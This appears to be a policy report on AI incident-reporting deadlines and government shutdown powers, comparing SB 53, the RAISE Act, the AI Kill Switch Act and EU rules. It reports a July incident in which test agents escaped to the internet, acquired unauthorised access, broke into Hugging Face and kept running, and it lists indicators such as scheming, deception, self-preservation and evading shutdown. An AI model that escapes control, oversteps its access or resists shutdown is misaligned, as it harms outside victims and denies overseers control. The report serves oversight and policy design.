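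Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it may choose whether to forward them to the governor, the federal government or another agency. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets no deadline for reviewing or forwarding reports and gives the office no power to stop a model. A company could report on time on a Friday evening and get no response until Monday. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also lets officials decide whether to forward reports, but it requires each large developer to give the state three named contacts, so officials would know whom to call with an urgent question.

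When a warning stalls inside a company, an employee can sometimes take it to the government. SB 53 protects safety staff who tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The legislature removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

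### What developers, cloud providers and victims can see

A developer that runs its own model can record what its agents read, write and do, and often their written reasoning, but it may not know what happens afterwards on someone else's computers. Gomez and colleagues conclude that, for most kinds of incident, almost nobody except the developer can see the danger before it causes harm, and that developers have the least incentive to report it. They consider this an argument for compulsory reporting.

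A cloud provider, which rents out computers, can see which account is using them, how heavily, and where the traffic goes. It usually can't tell what an agent is trying to do, and a burst of activity from a runaway agent may look like a busy customer's. Its advantage is seeing several customers at once. In July, the agents used an outside computer as a base and had accounts on four other services, so other companies may have held part of the evidence without recognising it.

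A victim can see the damage but often can't tell whose system caused it, as Hugging Face found in July. None of the reporting rules discussed below requires a victim to tell an AI regulator. SB 53 lets members of the public submit reports, but the state doesn't have to review them.

Sometimes the evidence is outside all three. Gomez and colleagues describe a Russian influence campaign that used AI to write fake news. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the campaign, and Gomez and colleagues think that even complete data sharing between AI companies would not have revealed it.

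### The Institute for Security and Technology's warning indicators

Monitoring works better if people agree on what to look for. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, adapt a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. They separate indicators, which are behaviours that could signal a coming loss of control, from indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. They propose seven indicators:

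- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that people didn't intend
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the system's operators
- deception
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or hiding errors
- acquiring resources without permission, including passwords and elevated access
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation
- drift, the gradual loss of safe behaviour during use

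Some of these seven are much easier to detect quickly than others. An agent that acquires a password leaves a trace that software can flag within seconds. Detecting scheming requires judging the agent's purpose, which might take investigators weeks. For a fast failure, unauthorised access is probably the most useful of the seven, and it was prominent in July.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found examples of all seven indicators in experiments, research or commercial use. The appearance of an indicator therefore can't be enough to trigger emergency action, because the emergency would never end. They propose warning levels instead. Level 0 is normal operation, and at level 1 the behaviour appears only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that agree, and level 3 covers a consistent pattern of real incidents. Level 4 involves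 widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

The July incident doesn't fit this scale well. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but it did measurable harm to another company, which suggests level 4. The scale also depends on comparing incidents across companies, which takes time. A government could use it to decide how much to prepare over the coming year, but it would hardly help decide whether to stop a particular system on the night of an incident. The scale suits its designers' expectation that loss of control will emerge gradually.

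### What the deadlines require

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Newsweek reports that California's November proposal would cut the 15 days to 48 hours for most incidents and keep 24 hours for "imminent catastrophic risks". New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

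Two federal bills would add national reporting duties. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the US House of Representatives, is mainly about shutdowns but would also require incident reports within 15 days. The AI Incident Reporting Act would set a seven-day deadline, and in the most serious cases the Commerce Department would have to inform Congress within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS.

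The European Union has two sets of deadlines for reporting incidents. The first, in Article 73 of the AI Act, covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). The second, in the Code of Practice, already applies to developers of general-purpose models who have signed the code.

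| Rule | Time allowed | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering a critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours | Discovering that such an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| California's November proposal | 48 hours, or 24 for imminent catastrophic risks | For legislators to settle | For legislators to settle |
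| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | 15 days | Becoming aware of a covered incident | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | 7 days | Discovering certain dangerous incidents | Department of Commerce |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | Becoming aware of a serious incident | National market regulators |
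| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Learning that the model was involved | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining, or having facts that support a reasonable belief, that a critical safety incident has occurred | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| RAISE Act, imminent danger | 24 hours | Same as SB 53 | An appropriate authority, such as the police |

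The event that starts a reporting deadline can matter more than the number of days allowed. Under SB 53, the deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident, so a company can delay it by investigating slowly. The RAISE Act makes this harder because the clock starts once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a report immediately after the company finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, and the number of days is only an outer limit.

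The definition of a reportable incident can matter even more. SB 53 lists four kinds. Three require actual harm: death or injury after a model's weights are stolen or tampered with, death or injury from a loss of control, or harm large enough to count as a catastrophe under the law. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An earlier version of the bill required less proof of harm, but legislators narrowed the definition in response to opposition.

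The July incident probably doesn't meet any of the four definitions. Nobody was hurt, the known damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold, and investigators found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people. The RAISE Act uses the same four definitions, so its 72-hour reporting deadline probably wouldn't have applied either.

The 24-hour rule has the same weakness in both states, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If an agent takes over a chemical plant's controls and could release a poisonous gas within hours, the law may not require a report until someone is hurt, unless the agent has deceived its developer.

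The AI Kill Switch Act does not require proof of harm for several kinds of incident, including a model's interference with an order to shut down. But it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which could cover the OpenAI incident because the company's agents were taking a structured test. A regulator could argue that breaking into another company was not part of the test. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) links the bill's timing to the incident, but the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. This may explain why the exclusion is so poorly suited to the incident.

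### The deadlines beside the July incident

Even if every rule had covered the incident, the effect of the deadlines would have depended heavily on when they started to run. The table shows when a report would have been due if the clock had started with the alert on 27 June, the first theft of Hugging Face's data on 11 July, or OpenAI's discovery on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

| Time allowed | From 27 June | From 11 July | From 20 July |
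|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 28 June | 12 July | 21 July |
| 48 hours | 29 June | 13 July | 22 July |
| 72 hours | 30 June | 14 July | 23 July |
| 7 days | 4 July | 18 July | 27 July |
| 15 days | 12 July | 26 July | 4 August |

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping its test runs on 19 July. A report on any date in the last column would have come too late to affect the attack, though an early one might have helped officials check whether OpenAI had shut everything down. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, sooner than most of these rules would have required.

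If OpenAI had noticed the theft the moment it happened (middle column), a 24-hour report would have come before the agents copied source code, and a 48-hour report about nine and a half hours before their last recovered action. A 72-hour report would have come after the attack on Hugging Face but could still have exposed the agents that kept running at OpenAI for another five days.

If the deadline had started with the June alert, even a seven-day limit would have produced a report by 4 July, four days before the agents got back onto the internet. That would have been more useful than a 24-hour deadline that started when OpenAI understood what had happened. The official receiving the report would still have had to see why the alert mattered, which OpenAI's own staff did not.

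The most useful message would have been from Hugging Face to OpenAI. Hugging Face had evidence of the attack by 13 July, and a government office could have sent the details to every large developer and ordered each to check its own systems. If OpenAI had checked promptly and carefully, it might have responded several days earlier. Publicity alone wasn't enough, because OpenAI had read about the break-in by 17 July without making the connection.

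Deadlines of 24 to 72 hours could help stop a failure that lasts for days, if the trigger for reporting comes early and the recipient can act. A 15-day deadline is mainly useful for learning from the failure. At the illustrative doubling time of 12 hours, harm would double 30 times in 15 days, a billionfold increase, so the failure would run out of targets long before the report was due. The Code of Practice also requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), and these too are mainly useful for learning. California's yearly summary of incidents, due from January 2027, could help developers avoid repeating each other's mistakes.

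Europe's rules covered more of what happened in July, and OpenAI reported the incident there. But the two-day limit probably did not apply, because it is for disruptions of critical infrastructure and this was a break-in at a company that hosts datasets. The European Commission could not demand information or recall a model until 2 August, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

### A test of when to raise the alarm

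Gomez and colleagues tested whether eight escalation criteria, which they drew from rules for AI, public health, finance, aviation and other fields, would identify the incidents that deserve international attention. An assessor asks whether AI contributed to the incident, whether the incident is within the rules' scope, and whether it is on a short list that always requires escalation: help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen model weights, or a developer's loss of control. The other criteria cover links to earlier incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible effects in other countries, and near misses.

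The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents, then changed details of each to see when the result would change.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hacking with Claude; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm among chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert other authorities | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
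| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting with AI; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the hacking campaign. They also covered the Moltbook exposure as a near miss. Researchers had reached 1.5 million access tokens in less than three minutes, but little harm had occurred. The criteria were harder to apply to the Grok images and the psychological harm, neither of which reached the "severe" level in any single category. Both led to escalation only because the assessors grouped many small harms together.

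Two of the discarded cases show the problem with asking about AI's role first. Nobody had confirmed that AI helped the alleged ricin plotters, and in the school shooting AI was a possible source of warning, not a cause. An AI regulator may be right to discard these cases, but in a fast failure responders may have to act before they can confirm what caused it.

The study can't provide a detection rate because it covered only ten cases, and the researchers chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and judged the results themselves. It also gives little weight to speed. The researchers used the speed of spread to judge how urgent an incident was, not whether to escalate it, and they left out delays in detection. The criteria would probably have caught the July incident as a loss of developer control, but only after someone at OpenAI had recognised it as one.

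The study is more persuasive about why existing rules miss incidents. Some require reports only after harm is confirmed, as SB 53 mostly does. Others use tests that developers can't easily apply, such as the AI Act's reference to breaches of fundamental rights law. The study favors measurable criteria like those in an EU rule for banks and other financial firms, which include whether an incident affects more than 10% of users, lasts over 24 hours or costs more than €100,000. It also found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses, although aviation investigators have long studied them without assigning blame.

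### Incidents caused by several systems

Most reporting rules assume that a single company's system caused the incident. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 73 for making this assumption. The paper gives the example of German petrol stations, where pricing programs reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement between the companies.

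A retailer's AI agent might order more stock because prices are rising, while a supplier's agent raises prices because orders are rising and a bank's agent extends credit to cover the larger bills. If the retailer then collapses, each company could check its own agent and find that it followed its instructions. None would have clearly established that its system caused the harm, so all three might decide they have nothing to report.

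The Act is somewhat broader than this suggests, because its definition of a serious incident includes indirect harm from a system. But its two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement" would rarely help. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), such an infringement must break EU law that protects individuals' interests, and one version of the definition requires the same operator to be responsible in at least three countries. Agents from several companies, each acting lawfully, would meet neither condition.

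Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidelines to cover interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many events. They also want a route for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report, which matters because an outsider may be the first to notice a pattern. A simple addition would be to require every company whose agent took part in a serious incident to report it, whether or not the agent caused it. The regulator could then combine the reports to work out what happened, though it would also receive many from companies that had done nothing wrong.

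### An early warning system modelled on banking supervision

Bank regulators faced a similar problem in the 2008 financial crisis, when each bank's risks looked manageable on their own but many banks had made the same bets. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a two-layer system, based on the rules that followed the crisis, for AI that companies use internally.

The first layer moves warnings to people who can act on them. Company staff, outside testers or researchers send a report in a standard format to a government coordinator. The coordinator ranks it by severity and passes it to the specialist group responsible for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group has agreed in advance on immediate steps, such as isolating a network or revoking access. The coordinator also looks for patterns across companies, such as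 the same trick defeating two developers' safeguards within one reporting period.

The second layer sets how much protection a model needs before anything goes wrong. One of its three measures estimates how much damage a misaligned model m could do:

ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m)

Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) is a score that multiplies the computing power used to train a model (C) by the model's autonomy (A) and its reach into other systems (R), with A and R each on a scale from 0 to 1. A higher score calls for stricter controls, such as tighter limits on tools or more frequent audits. For example, a model with C = 100 and A = 0.9 might have an R of 0.01 in a sealed test, which gives a score of 0.9. If the model escapes and R rises to 0.5, the score becomes 45, fifty times as high.

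Mehta anticipates part of this problem by setting a minimum value of R for capable models and recalculating the score when a model's reach changes. But in July, OpenAI didn't know that its agents' reach had changed, so a score based on what the company believed about its test would have been low throughout the attack.

The second measure counts the hours experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, and gives more weight to independent testers and to those with fuller access. In Mehta's illustrative weights, an hour with ordinary access counts for a fifth of an hour with full access to the model's internals. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Companies would have a reason to manipulate all three measures, as banks have manipulated their own risk estimates, so Mehta wants standard scoring tables and outside audits.

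The first layer addresses speed more directly, and a version of it might have connected Hugging Face's evidence to OpenAI. The second adjusts over weeks or months, though a dangerous test result could trigger tighter controls at once. Neither layer exists yet. Mehta suggests two US agencies to run a voluntary trial, but neither agency has the power to demand reports, and the exercises to measure how fast the system works are only planned. He also warns that a government could misuse such a system to spy on companies or punish those it dislikes. As a last resort, a central bank can lend money in a banking panic, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a misaligned AI system that has spread.

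### False alarms and too many reports

Dangerous behaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million runs a day, of which ten are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others would raise about 1,009 alarms, and only nine would be real. If each alarm took half an hour to check, the company would need about 63 people working eight-hour days. A second automatic check that removed 95% of the false alarms would reduce that to about four people, but if it dismissed one of the nine real alarms, two dangerous runs a day would go unnoticed instead of one.

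Whether to pause an agent before checking depends on what the pause costs. A company should pause if

chance that the alarm is real > cost of a pause / harm that the pause would prevent

In the example, the chance that an alarm is real before the second check is about 0.9%. If pausing a research run costs $500 and would prevent $100,000 of harm in a real case, the threshold for pausing is 0.5%, so the company should pause automatically even though over 99% of the alarms are false. If the agent helps run a hospital and a pause costs $50,000, the threshold for the same harm is 50%, so a person should check first. Automatic pauses therefore make most sense in internal tests like OpenAI's, where few outsiders depend on the agents.

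Reports to the government create a similar problem. The RAISE Act's penalty for failing to report can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while sending an unnecessary report is a small burden on a company. If regulators also required reports of near misses, officials could receive so many that they overlooked an urgent one. Gomez and colleagues suggest partly addressing this for continuous harms by setting a normal level and requiring a report only when the rate rises abnormally. That requires reliable data on normal rates, which outsiders don't yet have.

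Duplicate reports also waste time. If an AI agent steals personal data, the few people trying to stop it could have to report the incident under both AI and data protection law. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), by the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, calls for a single entry point for reporting AI incidents, which could reduce the paperwork without delaying the warning.

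A short first notice would help too. Article 73 lets a company send an incomplete report and add to it later, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. It also requires the company to tell the authorities before investigating in ways that alter the system and could hide the cause, which gives engineers another reason to send the notice early. A few lines naming the system, the suspected danger and a person to call would take minutes to write, and the full explanation could wait until the agents had stopped.

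## Legal powers to order a shutdown

Reporting a dangerous AI system achieves little if officials can only ask the company to stop it. A shutdown power would let them order the company to slow, restrict or stop the system. The United States has no law written for this purpose. President Trump has nevertheless said that we "always have something to stop them" (Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). In June 2026, his administration used an older law to much the same effect.

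### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive American technology. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The models returned on 1 July.

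Anthropic said the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method let the model find security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. On this account, the government worried that people would misuse the model, and no agent had escaped anyone's control.

The case shows that an American official can make a frontier model unavailable worldwide with one order to one company. It's harder to judge whether the order did more good than harm, because any harm it prevented can't be observed. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports Rozenshtein's objection that no coherent legal framework governs when the government may use this power. The order also didn't fully match the danger. As an export order, it was aimed only at foreigners, but an American criminal could have used the Amazon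 researchers' method just as easily.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a power specifically for AI emergencies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold the power and exercise it through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

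The bill covers a company that runs a large AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at normal cloud prices. Read literally, the revenue test could exempt a company's newest model, since a model launched in March earned nothing the year before. The department could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after. A company that only publishes open weights might also be exempt, though even if it were covered, it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded.

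Each covered company would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down altogether. The department would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to an earlier version.

The government could order any of the main actions after a "covered incident", which means one of the following:

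- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one
- behaviour that the developer or operator didn't intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
- a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions without permission

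The last item is so broad that it might cover a customer-service chatbot that had learned to flatter people to keep them talking. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so a flattering chatbot would hardly justify a shutdown.

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but doesn't need their agreement. The bill sets no standard of proof. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where possible and confirm that it has obeyed. The department then has to verify this and report to Congress.

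A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, and must obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't reply within five days, the request is treated as refused. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

Defying an order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day, and breaking the Act's other rules up to $2 million a day, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. A company earning $100 million a day from a model might find it cheaper to defy the order than to obey it. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the order, which is a stronger threat, but the response would then be only as fast as the court. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that when companies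 won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts, and that officials have no quick, lawful way to cut off the electricity instead.

In late November, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants it to pass before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't, he will be in a better position to promote a new version, because House Democrats have elected him to their leadership and will control the House from January.

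### Applying the Act to the July incident

Even if the bill had been law in July, it might not have allowed the government to stop OpenAI's agents. The main obstacle is the bill's exclusion for structured testing, which limits shutdown orders as well as reports. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the government could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached the internet. However, the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could still rely on that part of the exclusion.

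Some exclusion for testing makes sense, because testers deliberately provoke models into deception and disobedience, and companies would have a reason to test less if every success counted as an incident. If the exclusion ended as soon as a system affected anyone outside the test, it would protect ordinary testing, but a break-in at another company would still count as an incident.

Another obstacle is the requirement that a company offer its technology to third parties. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to others, which would leave out the unreleased research model behind most of the attack. An order covering only GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model, would have stopped about 5% of the activity. But the requirement appears in the definition of a covered company, not that of covered technology, so a company that qualifies because of its public models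 might have to stop its unreleased ones too. Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence about unreleased models.

The Secretary must also determine that an incident "has occurred". The government wouldn't have to wait for a disaster, but it would have to wait for something to go wrong outside a test. If testers discovered that a public model would sabotage a power station whenever it read a certain code word, the department couldn't order the company to withdraw it until the model did so or misbehaved in some other way. The sponsors' press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), describes a power over any system that "can cause catastrophic harm", which sounds much broader.

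The June withdrawal would probably not have met this requirement either. According to Anthropic, researchers had found a weakness, but the model had not yet done anything that the bill counts as an incident. If Congress passed the bill as it stands, the government would therefore still need export controls to do what it did in June.

The table compares several possible triggers with the events of the July incident, setting aside the exclusions. Each date is when the condition became true, whether or not any official knew.

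| Trigger | Where it appears | When the events met it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten deaths or $100 million in damage | AI Kill Switch Act | Probably never |
| A system pursuing an unintended goal | AI Kill Switch Act | Perhaps 26 May, when agents first reached the internet without permission |
| Evidence of a credible risk | AI Kill Switch Act, but only for companies' own milder measures | Late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent online |
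| A company refusing to contain its system | California's November proposal | Never, because OpenAI stopped the tests without an order |

A broad trigger would have allowed the government to order a shutdown more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But this would have made no difference, because nobody had told the government, and OpenAI had begun to stop its tests before anyone connected them with the attack.

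The Act would have been more useful for checking that OpenAI had shut down every version of the research model. OpenAI at first missed one, which an inspection might have found sooner. The duty to maintain a means of shutdown could also have helped, if it applied to internal models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, told Roll Call that no law currently guarantees that companies can shut down a malfunctioning system.

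### California's proposal and its rivals

On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered California's agencies to draft new AI safety rules. The order revived the idea of a kill switch from a bill he vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). Five days later, he named the experts who would help (*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, Governor of California, 2026).

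The resulting November report recommends that companies develop shutdown procedures and have them verified, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could use this power if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Newsweek reports that the plan would have several layers of intervention rather than a single on-off switch.

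Waiting for a company to refuse lets the people who know the system best act first, and the state doesn't have to intervene if they do. But a company could spend three days investigating without ever refusing, so lawmakers could treat silence as a refusal after a fixed time. OpenAI's limit for its own staff is 30 minutes, and a state could reasonably allow a few hours.

California Governor-elect Becerra has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", but Congress might limit what he can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would bar states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast doesn't list shutdown orders among these subjects, so California might keep the power to stop a system but lose some of its power to get information about it.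 According to a later summary from Trahan's office, the bill would let states keep stricter laws.

Other bills in Congress also compete with Lieu's, including Senate bill 5417 and one from Representative Kean. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, published on 23 November, counts three emergency proposals from California and Congress and notes that none is law. It warns that although a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence, officials also need to know what evidence would justify a shutdown and whether the procedure works. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision.

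In September, the British government rejected an amendment that would have let it shut down data centers. One advantage of such a power is that officials could use it without knowing whose model was running inside. The objection Hale quotes, that American systems would overwhelm Britain anyway, does not account for this. But officials would have to find the right data center, and shutting it down would cut off every other customer there.

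### Choosing the trigger

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that refineries and chemical plants already have emergency shutdown systems, which halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Engineers can choose a sensible trigger because they know roughly what pressure would burst a tank. Nobody knows a comparable threshold for an AI system, so an official would have to decide whether to order a shutdown based on the probability of harm.

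The rule for when a company should pause an agent also works for a government order, once it allows for the chance s that the shutdown would prevent the harm. If p is the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of a shutdown and H the harm at stake, an order is worthwhile on average if

p > C / (s × H)

Suppose a shutdown costs $1 billion and would certainly avert $100 billion in harm if the danger is real. Ordering it is then worthwhile when the chance of real danger is above 1%. If officials gave 100 such orders, each with a 2% chance that the danger was real, the orders would cost $100 billion and avert about $200 billion in harm, even though about 98 of them would be false alarms.

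A policy like this would be very hard to sustain. There is a 67% chance that the first 20 orders would all be false alarms, and few officials would keep their jobs after 20 apparently pointless shutdowns costing $1 billion each. Their successors would probably wait for much stronger evidence, even if the danger had not changed.

The threshold also rises if the order might come too late. If a shutdown has only a 10% chance of preventing the harm, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. A slow procedure therefore makes it harder to justify using the power.

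Milder orders are justified at lower probabilities of harm. Suppose a model might cause $100 billion in harm, and slowing it would cost $50 million and avert 60% of that harm. Slowing it is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above about 0.08%. A full shutdown would cost another $950 million and avert the other 40%, which is worthwhile only above about 2.4%. Between those figures, the best choice is to slow the model and keep investigating. The graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act therefore not only spare companies unnecessary disruption but also allow action when the probability of harm is too low to justify a full shutdown.

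Officials might also wait for better evidence before acting. The table assumes that waiting would reveal for certain whether the danger was real, and that a shutdown at that point would still avert part of the $100 billion.

| Probability that the danger is real | Average net benefit of acting now | Waiting is better if this share of the harm would still be avoidable |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1 billion | More than 51% |
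| 5% | $4 billion | More than 81% |
| 10% | $9 billion | More than 91% |
| 50% | $49 billion | More than 99% |

Suppose the harm has reached $100 million and doubles every 12 hours until it reaches $100 billion. During a day's investigation it would grow to $400 million, less than 1% of the total, so waiting would be the better choice in every row. If the harm doubled every hour, it would reach $100 billion in about ten hours, and an order issued after a day's investigation would come much too late to help.

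This calculation favours investigation only if officials know how much harm has already occurred. If they believe the harm is $100 million when it is really $30 billion, they have less than a day left even at the slower rate. Officials who can't tell how large a failure is have a stronger reason to order at least a temporary slowdown.

### Who decides, and the danger of misuse

Lieu's bill specifies who would use the kill switch, but only partly resolves Lisa Klaassen and Frazier's doubts about what it would shut off and when. After an incident, a cabinet secretary could order anything from suspending one account to stopping a whole system, and the definition of an incident could include quite minor misbehaviour. California's proposal leaves more for legislators to decide, starting with what counts as an emergency.

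Public opinion could push officials to order a shutdown too readily. Klaassen and Frazier cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. After a frightening news report, a minister or governor might order a shutdown mainly to look decisive.

Political misuse is a worse possibility, and an earlier dispute suggests how it might happen. In 2026, Anthropic refused contract terms from the Pentagon because it thought they did too little to prevent the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, according to the Toda Peace Institute's *When the guardrails come off*. The defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally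 applies to companies with links to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

Those measures threatened Anthropic's business with the government and its contractors, but a shutdown power would threaten all of the company's business. The government might never need to give the order, because a company that feared a shutdown might accept a contract it would otherwise refuse. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks greater government control of frontier AI is inevitable, but warns that trusting it blindly could leave the technology to "capricious political appointees".

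Moving the power elsewhere wouldn't remove the danger. The Sanders and Casar bill would create a cabinet-level department for AI (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). That department might understand the evidence better than Homeland Security, but its head would also answer to the president. State officials have political interests too. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, according to Lost Coast Outpost, and a governor in that position could benefit from confronting an unpopular AI company.

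Some critics worry that criminals or foreign states could use a kill switch. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. It compares the act to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government plan for encrypted telephones that officials could unlock. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a similar but stronger objection.

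The comparison is imperfect because Lieu's bill doesn't give the government a key. Officials would order a shutdown, and the company would carry it out with its own controls. But an intruder who took over those controls could still cut off every hospital or bank that used the model, and a forged order might have the same effect. Many companies can already suspend a model, so some of this risk already exists, but a fixed requirement could make the controls easier for attackers to anticipate. Requiring two people to approve a full shutdown would reduce the risk but cause a short delay.

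### Time limits and review

An order under Lieu's bill has no expiry date. If the department ignored a company's request for reconsideration, the company could wait a week before the silence amounted to a refusal, and much longer for a court ruling. This delay is reasonable in a real emergency, because a company shouldn't be able to restart a dangerous system just by filing an appeal. But an official acting in bad faith could do serious damage before any court ruled.

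A short time limit would make abuse less profitable and honest orders easier to justify. If a shutdown costs $50 million a day, a 20-day order costs $1 billion and requires a probability above 1% in the example. A two-day order costs $100 million, so a probability above 0.1% would justify it, provided that two days are enough to establish the facts. An official could then act early on weak evidence and let the order lapse if the alarm proved false.

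Extending a shutdown order should require stronger evidence than issuing it, and approval from someone other than whoever issued it. For example, a judge could review every order within 72 hours, and the government would have to show that the danger was probably real or that the company had obstructed the investigation. The judge could hear secret evidence in private. Automatic review would matter most to a company afraid to challenge the government because it depended on federal contracts.

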